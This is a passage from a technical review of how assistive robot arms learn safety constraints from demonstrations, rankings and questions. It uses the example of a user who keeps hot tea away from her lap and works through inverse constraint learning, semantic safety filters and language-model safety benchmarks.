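That example treated the prohibition as a penalty in her reward function. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give a reason to treat it as a constraint instead. If a prohibition is part of the reward, a program can't easily tell which movements a person made to respect it and which she made to do the task well, so it struggles to apply the prohibition to a task with a different reward. Chou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot already knows the task's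 reward. Any path that looks permitted and would have scored better than hers must then contain at least one forbidden state.

Inferring constraints in this way is called inverse constraint learning. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, motivate it with the example of a friend in your kitchen. Whether you ask the friend to make toast or wash up, you expect them not to break your plates, though you never say so.

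### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues write J(π, f) for the average total of a quantity f that a policy π collects over a task. Let r be the task's reward, π_E the person's own policy and c a candidate constraint, which charges a cost in forbidden situations. The robot should

choose the policy π that maximises J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every candidate c.

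In other words, it should earn as much as it can while being at least as safe as the person, whichever candidate turns out to be her real rule. To solve this, they turn it into a game between two parts of a program, one that chooses a policy and one that chooses a constraint:

max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for breaking the constraint. The first part of the program looks for the policy with the highest reward after subtracting this penalty. It raises λ while the policy breaks the constraint more than the person does, and lowers it otherwise. The second part then picks a new constraint that best separates the policies found so far from the person's behaviour. The program alternates between the two parts, then keeps the constraint that does best on demonstrations it has set aside.

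Suppose the tea can reach the stand by three routes: over the woman's lap (length 3), around it (5) or past the pill box (6). When she moves the tea herself, she takes it around her lap. In the first round, the robot's policy has no constraints, so it takes the shortest route, over her lap. She never takes that route, so the program forbids crossing her lap. In the second round, the shortest remaining route is the one she takes, so the program makes no further corrections.

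The constraint c carries over to the next task, but the penalty for violating it does not. If the direct route saves 2 points, a penalty slightly above 2 keeps the tea off her lap. If it saves 20, the program raises the penalty above 20. Adjusting the penalty to each task avoids the problem with fixed penalties.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of the constraints the program finds leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the person and breaks her true constraint at most slightly more than she does. The proof holds even if she did not act optimally, but the true constraint must be among the candidates, and the result covers only the task she demonstrated.

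### Why one task misleads

Policies in training usually explore, so they sometimes take a route that isn't the best. With her lap forbidden and β = 1, the noisily rational model sends the robot past the pill box in 27 per cent of deliveries. The woman never goes that way with the tea, but only because it is longer. Forbidding the space above the pill box also helps to distinguish the robot's behaviour from hers, so the program forbids it. If the program keeps adding constraints in this way, it eventually forbids every place she didn't visit.

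The next day she wants her tea beside the pill box. A robot that had learned only from the first delivery would refuse or look for an absurd route to that spot.

If she steers that second delivery herself, she supplies the missing evidence, because she carries the tea through the space above the pill box. The multi-task version of the method considers only constraints that the person satisfied in all her tasks, so it discards this one. A ban on crossing her lap survives. The program then trains a separate policy for each task, with its own reward and its own price, and chooses one constraint for all of them together:

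max over c, min over π₁ … π_K, max over λ₁ … λ_K, of Σ [ J(π_E,k, r_k − λ_k c) − J(π_k, r_k − λ_k c) ].

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. In each of ten tasks, the ant had to get from a starting point on the left to a goal on the right, which changed from task to task. The demonstrations came from a program that knew where the walls were.

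A neural network trained on one task produced false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate network for each task and combining the results also failed, whether by averaging the ten networks or by taking the highest value for each place. This is unsurprising, since a passage that serves only one goal looks forbidden in the other nine tasks. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls. After one round, the robot's policies matched the demonstrations in reward and violations, although the program never had access to the real walls.

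This suggests that a user would teach the robot more by varying the deliveries she steers than by repeating them. A hundred identical deliveries to the stand would make the robot more certain of her usual route without showing whether the space above the pill box is off limits. But the maze had fixed walls, ten known rewards and a demonstrator that never tired, so it is a poor guide to how many deliveries a person would have to steer.

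### How many tasks are enough

To identify the constraint exactly, the robot needs as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Kim and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. The constraint assigns a penalty to every pair, so a flat boundary separates the safe policies from the unsafe ones. Determining a flat boundary in d dimensions takes d points, just as determining a line in a plane takes two.

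Each policy must also be the best possible for its task, and none may be a mixture of the others. In every task, the person must have been able to earn more reward without the constraint. Watching her fetch cold water doesn't help the robot learn the rule about hot liquid, because the rule doesn't reduce her reward in that task.

Suppose the robot divides the space around the table into 1,000 cells and can move the mug in six directions. That makes 6,000 state-action pairs, or 12,000 if it also records whether the drink is hot. At ten suitable new tasks a day, she would need more than three years to cover all 12,000 pairs.

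Kim and colleagues argue that exact recovery is the wrong aim, because the robot only has to know the constraint where its tasks will take it. They prove a weaker guarantee for new tasks that come from the same distribution as the ones it learned from. The number of tasks it needs grows in proportion to

log(N / δ) · (2T)² / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate constraints, T the length of a task in steps, δ the chance that the guarantee fails and ε the error allowed. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Extra candidates are cheap by comparison. With δ at 5 per cent, going from a thousand candidates to a million requires only 1.7 times as many tasks.

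The guarantee covers only the average over tasks, which makes it weak for a safety rule. If one in every 500 deliveries is soup and the robot always carries the soup over the woman's lap, the average rises by only 0.002 violations per delivery. The guarantee also doesn't apply if her tasks change, for instance when she moves house or starts cooking again.

### Finding regions that must be unsafe

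Chou and colleagues had already studied constraints shared across tasks before Kim and colleagues' work, and they approached the problem by elimination. Their 2018 method divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it isn't. It then generates many paths that would have cost less than the person's. To do so it starts from one such path, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result only if it is still cheaper and physically possible, and repeats. The values must satisfy two conditions:

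- the sum of O over the cells of each demonstration is 0;
- the sum of O over the cells of each cheaper path is at least 1.

Suppose the short path to the stand crosses three cells: one at the table's edge, one over the lap and one at the edge of the stand. If the woman has carried hot tea through the first and third before, the cell over the lap must be forbidden. If she has carried it through only the first, either of the other two could explain her detour. The program tests each cell by assuming it is safe and checking whether the conditions can still hold. If they can't, the cell must be forbidden.

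In a small example, a 5-by-5 grid contains a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden regions. The table shows how many remain.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the paths taken | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper paths not taken | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further demonstration could narrow the three candidates to one, because they differ in two cells and no task offers a better path that passes through only one of those cells.

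More generally, the method can prove that a state on a more efficient path is forbidden only if all the other states on that path are known to be safe, so the forbidden state must lie within one step of a safe one. If the arm moves at 20 centimetres a second and the program records its position ten times a second, only the outer 2 centimetres of the forbidden region can be proven forbidden. Parts of that layer may also stay unproven. Beside a long straight edge, for example, the person already moves in a straight line, so the program has no shorter path to compare with hers.

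Under the method's assumptions, any space it marks as certainly forbidden is forbidden, but it may leave much of the forbidden space unmarked. This guarantee is of limited use when a robot carries hot tea above someone's lap, because the robot could still scald the person if it treated unmarked space as safe.

A later version of the method, in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019), deals with this by also identifying what is certainly safe. The program assumes that the region has a simple shape, such as a box, and classifies any position as safe, unsafe or uncertain. Assuming a shape lets it generalise to positions the person never demonstrated. For example, if the permitted tilt of a mug is a single range, and the person has held it at 8 degrees to either side, then every angle in between is also safe. A cautious robot can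 stay within the certainly safe region.

Their main test resembles the case of the woman at the table. A seven-joint arm must bring a cup to a person without tilting it too far or coming too close to the person. The program had to learn the limits on three coordinates and three angles. It recovered them almost exactly from seven computer-generated demonstrations. It also did well with five demonstrations by a human, who moved a simulated arm in virtual reality, though it misjudged the limit on one angle until the fifth. Chou and colleagues had told the program in advance that the limits formed a box, and they report choosing demonstrations that were informative about the constraint, which a user going about her day wouldn't do.

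### Keeping the uncertainty

In a cluttered home, the region that is certainly safe may be too small for the robot to do anything in. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, therefore keep a belief over all the constraints that could explain the demonstrations. A constraint has likelihood 1 if the demonstrations are locally optimal under it, meaning that no small permitted change would improve them, and 0 otherwise. Applying Bayes' rule removes the constraints with likelihood 0 and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

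In the grid example, the three remaining possibilities are that only the first doubtful cell is forbidden, only the second is, or both are. If these are equally probable, each cell has a two-thirds probability of being forbidden. The robot looks for the most efficient plan whose probability of being safe is at least 1 − ε, so with ε at 5 per cent it would avoid both cells. As it moves, it gathers information about the constraints, updates its belief and plans again. This works well for an obstacle the robot can detect by sensing or touch, but badly for a rule about tea and laps, because the robot would notice its error mainly from the woman's reaction.

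A likelihood of 0 or 1 also does not allow for mistakes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) instead uses the noisily rational model, in which the person may take a poor route as long as it is permitted. Forbidding a path removes it from the model's denominator, which makes each remaining path more probable. Their program looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. In the detour example, the probability that the woman goes around is 0.119 if nothing is forbidden and 1 if crossing her lap is forbidden, so each detour multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 8.4. A single crossing still rules out the prohibition because, as Scobee and Sastry acknowledge, the program can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

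For someone with a tremor, the model should allow for slips. In this example, a woman who has the rule still accidentally carries the tea over her lap once in a hundred deliveries. The table shows the robot's belief in the rule, which starts at 50 per cent, after a number of detours followed by one crossing.

| Detours before the crossing | Belief before it | Belief after it, no slips allowed | Belief after it, 1% slips allowed |
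|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 99% | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | over 99% | 0% | 87% |
| 10 | over 99% | 0% | over 99% |

When slips are allowed, an early slip still distorts the inference a lot, but a few more detours correct it, while nothing can correct it in the third column.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) takes groups of demonstrations ranked from better to worse and infers constraints that would explain the ranking. This lets the method learn from demonstrations that break a constraint and distinguish slight violations from severe ones. It also avoids computing a new policy for every candidate constraint, a step that makes many other methods slow. But someone has to supply the ranking, so part of the evidence is explicit feedback rather than behaviour.

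### What an undisturbed room shows

A robot may be able to infer some prohibitions before it has watched its user do anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room to reach a door, with a vase in its way. Nobody has mentioned the vase, but a person, Alice, has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

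The calculation is inverse reinforcement learning with the path missing. For each candidate reward function θ, the program adds up the probabilities of all the past paths that could have led to the room as it is now:

P(room | θ) = Σ P(path | θ), over all paths that end in this room.

Suppose taking the short path in the detour example breaks the vase. On each walk, Alice leaves the vase standing with probability 0.119 if she doesn't care about it, and 0.953 if she attaches a penalty of 5 to breaking it. After three walks, the probability that it is still standing is 0.2 per cent in the first case and 86 per cent in the second. A robot that finds the vase standing after three walks therefore has the same evidence as if it had watched three detours.

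In small grid worlds, the program learned to avoid the vase. It also handled a case where a simple rule of "change as little as possible" fails. A toy train was moving around a track, and a robot that penalised any change to the room broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place. The program inferred that Alice cared whether the train worked but not where it was.

The program failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken from her known starting point to her goal. An intact vase was then equally likely whether or not she cared about it, so the program could not infer her preference, and the robot walked straight through the vase. The program did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting point, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to go around the vase.

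The program must also assume how long Alice has been acting in the room. If the assumed time is too short, its estimate of what she wants stays uncertain. Assuming too long a time did less harm to the prohibitions it inferred, because an object's longer survival is stronger evidence of care. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea from grids to simulated bodies with continuous movement. Its program could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of the skilled movement.

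An assistive robot would have to be careful with such evidence, because a room reflects the choices of whoever was able to change it, and in the home of someone with limited movement that is often another person. If the table has rings from hot mugs everywhere except along the edge nearest the woman, she may keep hot drinks away from that edge, or a caregiver may have put them down where it was convenient. A vase may be intact because her wheelchair doesn't fit through that part of the room. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people with different goals.

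The inferred preferences also favour leaving everything as it is, which conflicts with any request to tidy up. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) propose separating what Alice was trying to do from what she wanted to keep unchanged. One of their suggestions is to watch one person do different tasks, which is also how Kim and colleagues find a constraint that the tasks share.

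### Learning without unsafe trials

The game between policy and constraint has a drawback that isn't obvious in a maze, which is that the program tries out policies that break the rule it is still learning. This is harmless in a simulator, but the simulator has to model the arm, the tea and the user accurately. Some methods learn from recorded data instead, but Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) point out in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that the main earlier one still needs recordings of behaviour that may have broken the constraint. Collecting such recordings with hot tea would be too dangerous.

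Zhang and colleagues use only safe demonstrations. Their method relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. Leaving out the terms for how the arm moves, they say that at every point of the person's path

∇r = λ∇c, with c ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λ · c = 0.

Here ∇r is the direction in which a small change would increase the reward, and ∇c is the direction that leads most steeply into the forbidden region. Where the path isn't touching the boundary, λ is 0 and no small change would increase the reward. Where a small change would increase it, λ is positive and c must be exactly 0, so the path is touching the boundary. As the woman steers around her lap, shifting the curve slightly inwards would shorten it, so the boundary should run along the inside of the curve. On the straight stretches, a shift wouldn't increase the reward, so the method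 gives no information about what lies beside them.

The program first learns a model of how the system moves from the demonstrations. It then uses this model to generate movements that are close to the person's but would have earned more reward, and treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour. A neural network learns the constraint from these examples and the conditions above, without a robot having to carry out the forbidden movements. Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated robot control tasks, the method recovered constraints better and produced safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from recordings.

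The method treats the edge of the person's demonstrated path as the limit of what she allows. If she leaves a margin of 10 centimetres because her hand is unsteady, the robot will treat that margin as forbidden too. This makes the robot slower but not more dangerous. The risk is greater away from the demonstrations, where the movement model has no data and the program has no counterfactual examples.

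Other recent work addresses the same trade-off between caution and usefulness. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) score each action on both its expected reward and its estimated safety, and test the method on benchmark tasks. The combined score is meant to keep the robot from imitating the demonstrations too cautiously or entering unsafe states to gain reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to train a control barrier function, a mathematical test of whether a command would take a system out of its safe region. In shared autonomy, such a function could check the blended command.

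### When the demonstrator has a joystick

Most of these methods assume that the robot knows the task's reward. A formula gives the reward for an ant in a maze, but the woman's reward includes how tired she is, how much she dislikes switching modes and whether the tea is going cold. If the robot also doesn't know where she is taking the mug, what looks like a detour may be the direct route to somewhere else. Kim and colleagues discuss a method that needs no reward because it treats everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe and only recombines what the person has done. They object that a robot using it could perform very badly on a new task.

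A robot that assumes the wrong reward can infer a rule that the person does not have. Suppose the short path over her lap requires three mode switches, each as unpleasant to her as one unit of length, and the detour requires none. The short path is then as unpleasant to her as 6 units of length and the detour as 5, so she would usually take the detour even without a rule. One detour should raise the robot's belief in a penalty of 5 from 50 per cent to 58, and five detours should raise it to 83. A robot that counts only length would reach 89 per cent after one detour and more than 99.99 after five, even though the detours mostly reflect the design of the joystick.

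This is a realistic worry. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how a joystick with modes breaks an expert's demonstration into separate segments, although the robot could have made one smooth movement. Their method infers from the demonstrations how far each situation is from completing the task, then lets the robot find a better way to complete it. This improves efficiency, but it removes the detours that constraint learning needs. A robot that smooths out the awkward corners caused by the joystick might also straighten the curve around her lap. To avoid this, it has to distinguish the detours she chose from those the joystick forced on her.

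Even people without disabilities don't always demonstrate tasks competently. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people aged 24 to 40 taught a robot arm tasks on a board by guiding it with their hands, by joystick and by gesture. About 4 per cent of the 168 demonstrations, or roughly seven, were unsafe because carrying them out could have damaged the board or the robot. If a learning method relies on every demonstration being flawless, a single unsafe one can be enough to prevent it from identifying a constraint.

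One remedy is to require a wider margin before calling a path forbidden. If the person's path may cost up to (1 + δ) times as much as the best possible one, Chou and colleagues count another path as certainly unsafe only if it costs less than the person's path cost divided by 1 + δ. The woman's detour has length 5 and the short path 3, so the short path counts as unsafe only if δ is less than two thirds. With a larger δ, she might have taken the detour through inefficient steering alone. In a driving simulator, where people steered around an obstacle, Chou and colleagues set this margin at about 10 per cent and let the probability of a prohibition fall gradually within it. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

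In this line of work, these recordings of human drivers and the virtual-reality cup task come closest to an assistive arm. Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested their methods only in simulation, with computer-generated demonstrations. A trial with people who depend on such an arm would show whether their detours are regular enough to learn from.

A robot can't learn about a danger that never came up in the demonstrations, even if they were perfect. If a caregiver always serves the soup, the woman never steers a bowl around her lap, and the robot has no detour to learn from. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) shows this problem in grid worlds. From 100 demonstrations, a program first picked out five true constraints, but the sixth it picked was false. The false constraint lay right at the edge of the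 area that the demonstrations covered, and the program missed the true constraints beyond it.

A robot could fill such gaps by arranging more useful demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration so that the person's path should reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. For the woman, though, the most informative demonstration would be carrying a hot drink from one side of her lap to the other, which would expose her to the accident the rule is meant to prevent. Cold water would be safe, but she would then have no reason to avoid her lap.

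## Learning standing safety objectives by asking

A robot can ask the woman at the table about hot liquid without lifting a mug. It can also ask about soup, which it has never seen her keep away from her lap because a caregiver always serves it. Suppose that during set-up she says, "Keep hot things away from me." Another person would roughly know what to do, but the robot needs to know which objects and body parts she means and how far apart to keep them, which she hasn't specified.

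### From a sentence to a check

To follow the rule, the robot needs a test it can apply to every movement, such as whether the mug is at least 30 centimetres from her lap. The table shows how a first attempt at this test might go wrong and what the robot could ask to fix each part.

| Her words | First attempt | What goes wrong | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot things" | Mugs, kettles and pans | Leaves out soup, includes cold tea | "Does that include hot food?" |
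| "away" | At least 30 centimetres | A full mug could splash further | "Is this far enough?", while the arm holds an empty mug there |
| "from me" | Her lap and chest | Leaves out her hands and feet | "Does that include your hands and feet?" |
| No exception mentioned | Applies always | She can't drink her tea | "May I bring the mug to your mouth when you ask for a sip?" |

If the robot has an 80 per cent chance of getting each of the rule's four parts right, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole rule right only 41 per cent of the time. If a question raises each chance to 95 per cent, that figure rises to 81 per cent.

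If the robot's safety rule is too broad, the user soon complains that the arm stops short of her mouth, but nobody notices that a rule is too narrow until the arm is holding soup over her lap. The robot should therefore use concrete cases to ask mainly about what the rule may have left out. The user can correct "I would carry soup over your lap, but not tea. Is that right?" much more easily than "Have I understood your rule?"

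### A filter between the command and the arm

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how a program can turn such rules into limits on a real robot arm. Its semantic safety filter checks each command before it reaches the arm and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. The filter is called semantic because its limits depend on what the objects are. An ordinary collision check would let the arm hold a cup of water above a laptop, since the two aren't touching.

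The filter uses cameras that measure colour and depth to build a three-dimensional map of labelled objects. It then queries a language model about each object and the item the arm is carrying. The output lists any unsafe spatial relationships between the two, such as "above" or "around", from a set of 12. It also specifies whether the arm should be cautious near the object and whether the gripper may turn freely. When the arm is carrying a cup of water and the object is a laptop, the output is "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation".

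The program turns each unsafe relationship into a region that the gripper must not enter. For "above", it copies the laptop's outline to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around both copies. A function h is negative inside this shape, zero on its surface and positive outside. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a function that is zero at the boundary and grows with h. The gripper can approach quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer.

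For the woman's rule, h could be the mug's distance from her lap minus 30 centimetres. With α(h) = 2h per second, the mug could approach at up to 40 centimetres a second when it is 50 centimetres away and up to 10 centimetres a second when it is 35 centimetres away. At 30 centimetres, it could not move any closer. "Caution" makes α smaller. With α(h) = 0.5h per second, the speed limits at 50 and 35 centimetres would fall to 10 and 2.5 centimetres a second.

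In theory, a gripper that starts outside the forbidden region never enters it, but this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the map and the language model's answers. If the cameras miss the woman's hand, the filter doesn't protect it. Brunke and colleagues label objects by their appearance, and a mug of hot tea can look like a mug of cold tea. The robot would need a temperature sensor, or would have to treat every mug as hot until she told it otherwise.

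Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm, both with a person steering it remotely and with learned movements in a kitchen. The language model generates their rules from common sense, without input from the user. A designer could add the woman's own sentence to the prompt and have the robot read the resulting limits back to her. With 30 objects in the room and 12 relationships, there are 360 possible prohibitions for each thing the arm carries. The language model could pick out the few worth confirming, which would save her many questions.

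Other rules, such as "don't lift the mug until my hands are on the armrests", concern the order of events. Safety Chip, a system listed in *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), checks proposed actions against rules of this kind, blocks any that break them and prompts the robot's language model again.

### How reliably language models apply safety rules

In March 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether a model recognises undesirable instructions to a robot. The researchers also studied robot constitutions, which are lists of plain-language rules that go into the model's prompt. A program wrote the rules from hospital injury reports and pictures of everyday scenes, then amended them. With the best constitution, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3 per cent of the time. Amending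 one constitution raised its score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

A user can read and change such a list, which she can't do with the weights of a neural network. But a list can score highly without suiting her. Sermanet and colleagues used a vote to settle disagreements about what was desirable, and they acknowledge that the answer can differ between individuals. Someone who can't feel heat in her legs may need a rule that most voters would find excessive.

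Models are also worse at applying a rule to a scene than at recognising a danger described in words. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using a new version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 read short descriptions of risky situations and picked the most likely injury from four options, with an average accuracy of 92.3 per cent. When they had to judge how an action would change the risk, the best score was 74 per cent.

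In another test, models received a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and had to point to the objects in a picture that they could safely handle. Pointing at a forbidden object counted as a violation, and the models' violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent across 164 pairs of rules and pictures. The rules mostly concerned the robot's own limits, but a model that can't tell which objects are too heavy may also struggle to tell which are too hot. Giving the models more time to reason helped, and those that Jindal and colleagues trained on worked examples did best.

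Those results are a year old, and newer models probably do better. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's actions and calls other programs to carry them out. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

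These are the company's claims about its own model. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* (undated) describes the feature that stops a robot near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site. For now, it seems safer to have a language model draft the woman's rule and a separate filter enforce it than to rely on the model's judgement for every movement.

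### Ranking movements

She may not know how far 30 centimetres is, or how much tilt she would tolerate. The robot can instead show her several movements and ask her to rank them. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, describe each movement ξ by a list of features Φ(ξ) and her preferences by a list of weights ω. The probability that she picks ξ as the best of a set Q is

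P(ξ | Q, ω) = exp(β · ω · Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · ω · Φ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over the movements ξ′ in Q. This is the noisily rational model again, except that the robot knows exactly which alternatives she considered, because it showed them to her. A ranking counts as a series of choices. She picks the best movement, then the best of those left, and the robot multiplies the probabilities.

She ranks the three routes for the tea, putting the one around her lap (length 5) first, the one past the pill box (6) second and the one over her lap (3) last. With β = 1, this ranking has a probability of 62 per cent if crossing her lap has a penalty of 5, and 0.5 per cent if it has none. The ranking therefore multiplies the odds that the penalty exists by about 115, whereas one detour multiplied them by 8. Most of the extra evidence comes from her second choice, because she preferred even the longest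 route to crossing her lap.

The robot must also decide which movements to show. Dennler and colleagues compared three methods. The first chooses the set of movements with the greatest information gain. These are easy to tell apart, but they don't get better as the robot learns, so the user may think the robot is ignoring her. The second, an optimisation method called CMA-ES, favours movements like those she has ranked highly, but they can become too similar to tell apart. The third, CMA-ES-IG, also looks for movements like those she has ranked highly, then picks the most informative among them.

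Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 tried all three methods on a robot arm that handed them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and on a small social robot that expressed emotions through gestures. They ranked three movements at a time for five minutes per task, then rated the method.

| Average score | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
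| Place in overall ranking (0 worst, 2 best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

CMA-ES-IG was significantly better than both CMA-ES and information gain on adaptation and overall ranking, but on ease of use it was significantly better only than CMA-ES. The study measured what people thought of the teaching, not whether the robot learned the right preferences. Dennler and colleagues checked accuracy with 100 simulated users and found that information gain was slightly more accurate than CMA-ES-IG with 8 features but clearly less accurate with 16 or 32.

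Showing a person better and better movements works well for learning her preferences about comfort. It works less well for finding a safety limit, because the robot soon stops showing movements near that limit. To learn how close a mug may come to her, for example, the robot should ask her to compare a few movements near the suspected limit, on a screen or with an empty mug.

A robot can't learn from rankings about anything its features leave out. Dennler and colleagues' program learned its features from the positions of the arm's joints, which are the same whether the arm is carrying hot tea or cold water. A ranking also shows only that the person likes one movement less than another, so the designer needs to let her mark a movement as never acceptable.

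### Accepting or rejecting a plan

It takes people less effort to judge one plan than to rank three. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a browser game in which people guided three simulated robot scouts across a dangerous map. The scouts had four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Each player received percentages showing how much each goal mattered. The scouts didn't know these percentages and started by assuming 25 per cent for each goal.

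In every round each scout proposed a route, and the player accepted or rejected it. The scouts assumed that

P(accept) = exp(β · θ · f₁) / (exp(β · θ · f₁) + exp(β · θ · f₀)),

where θ is the list of percentages, f₁ describes the expected results for the four goals with the proposed route, and f₀ describes them without it. They also assumed that the player was teaching them, and would therefore choose the combination of answers that brought their estimate closest to the true percentages.

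The scouts always proposed the route that was best by their current estimate, even if another would have been more informative. Yuan and colleagues argue that highly informative proposals tend to be ones the robot is unsure about, which makes the robot look unreliable. A proposal that reflects the robot's estimate also shows the player where that estimate is wrong.

The analysis covered 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a brief reason, and the third saw a fuller explanation of benefits and drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The scores were 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, though the last two did not differ significantly. If no goals are tied, the scouts ordered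 about 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs of goals correctly.

The scouts learned most of this in the first quarter of the game. Full explanations also gave players the most accurate idea of what the scouts believed, but didn't increase players' trust in them.

Explanations would matter for the woman at the table too. If the robot asks, "Shall I take the short way?", she may agree without realising that the short way crosses her lap. If it asks, "Shall I take the tea over your lap, which saves two seconds?", she knows what she is agreeing to. If she refuses, and the detour is the only alternative, the robot gets exactly as much evidence from her answer as it did from one detour, and gets it before moving the tea.

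However, Yuan and colleagues' method can't represent a standing safety objective. All four goals are desirable, and their percentages must add up to 100, so enough progress on one can always make up for a loss on another. Once the filter has ruled out the unsafe routes, the method could help the robot learn how much she values speed over smoothness.

### Asking about a change in behaviour

The robot can also watch for behaviour it doesn't understand and ask the user about it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a robot to throw away a can. She steers the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around an electric drill. The instruction is the same both times, so something she hasn't mentioned must explain the difference.

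The method compares pairs of demonstrations. If the movements differ a lot and the instruction doesn't explain why, the program describes both scenes to GPT-4 and asks what hidden preference might explain the difference. GPT-4 lists candidates, such as "avoid electronics", with a probability for each. If the entropy of these probabilities is below 1, the program adopts the most probable candidate. Otherwise, it asks the user to state her preference in her own words. GPT-4 then identifies which objects matter under that preference, and the robot learns to imitate her with everything else hidden from it.

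Peng and colleagues first tested the method without questions, in nine simulated scenarios with 20 demonstrations each. In one, the robot had to sweep food around a stove when the stove was hot. The method tended to do better than a method that used only the instruction and another that imitated the raw pictures, but the advantage was significant in only four scenarios.

Twelve people aged 18 to 29 then stated personal preferences, such as a favourite food or an object to avoid. As hoped, GPT-4's guesses were more uncertain for these than for common preferences. Participants found it much less frustrating to describe a preference than to edit a list of relevant objects, and robots that used their descriptions did better than robots that guessed. Participants answered at a computer and did not steer a robot.

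Finally, they tried the version without questions on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After demonstrations in which it avoided a drill, it also avoided a laptop, which it had not seen in training, but walked across a pair of trousers. Most failures occurred because the program detected an object but described it badly.

A safety rule must generalise, as from a drill to a laptop, because the woman can't demonstrate every hot object she may own. But the entropy threshold could stop the program from asking an important question. Suppose she steers tea around her lap and cold water across it, and GPT-4 gives a probability of 80 per cent to "avoid hot drinks", 15 to "avoid anything hot" and 5 to "avoid drinks that stain". The entropy is below 1, so the program adopts the first rule without asking, and the robot would then carry hot soup over her lap. For rules about injury, the program should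 ask whenever a plausible alternative would forbid something that the most likely rule allows.

### What people leave out

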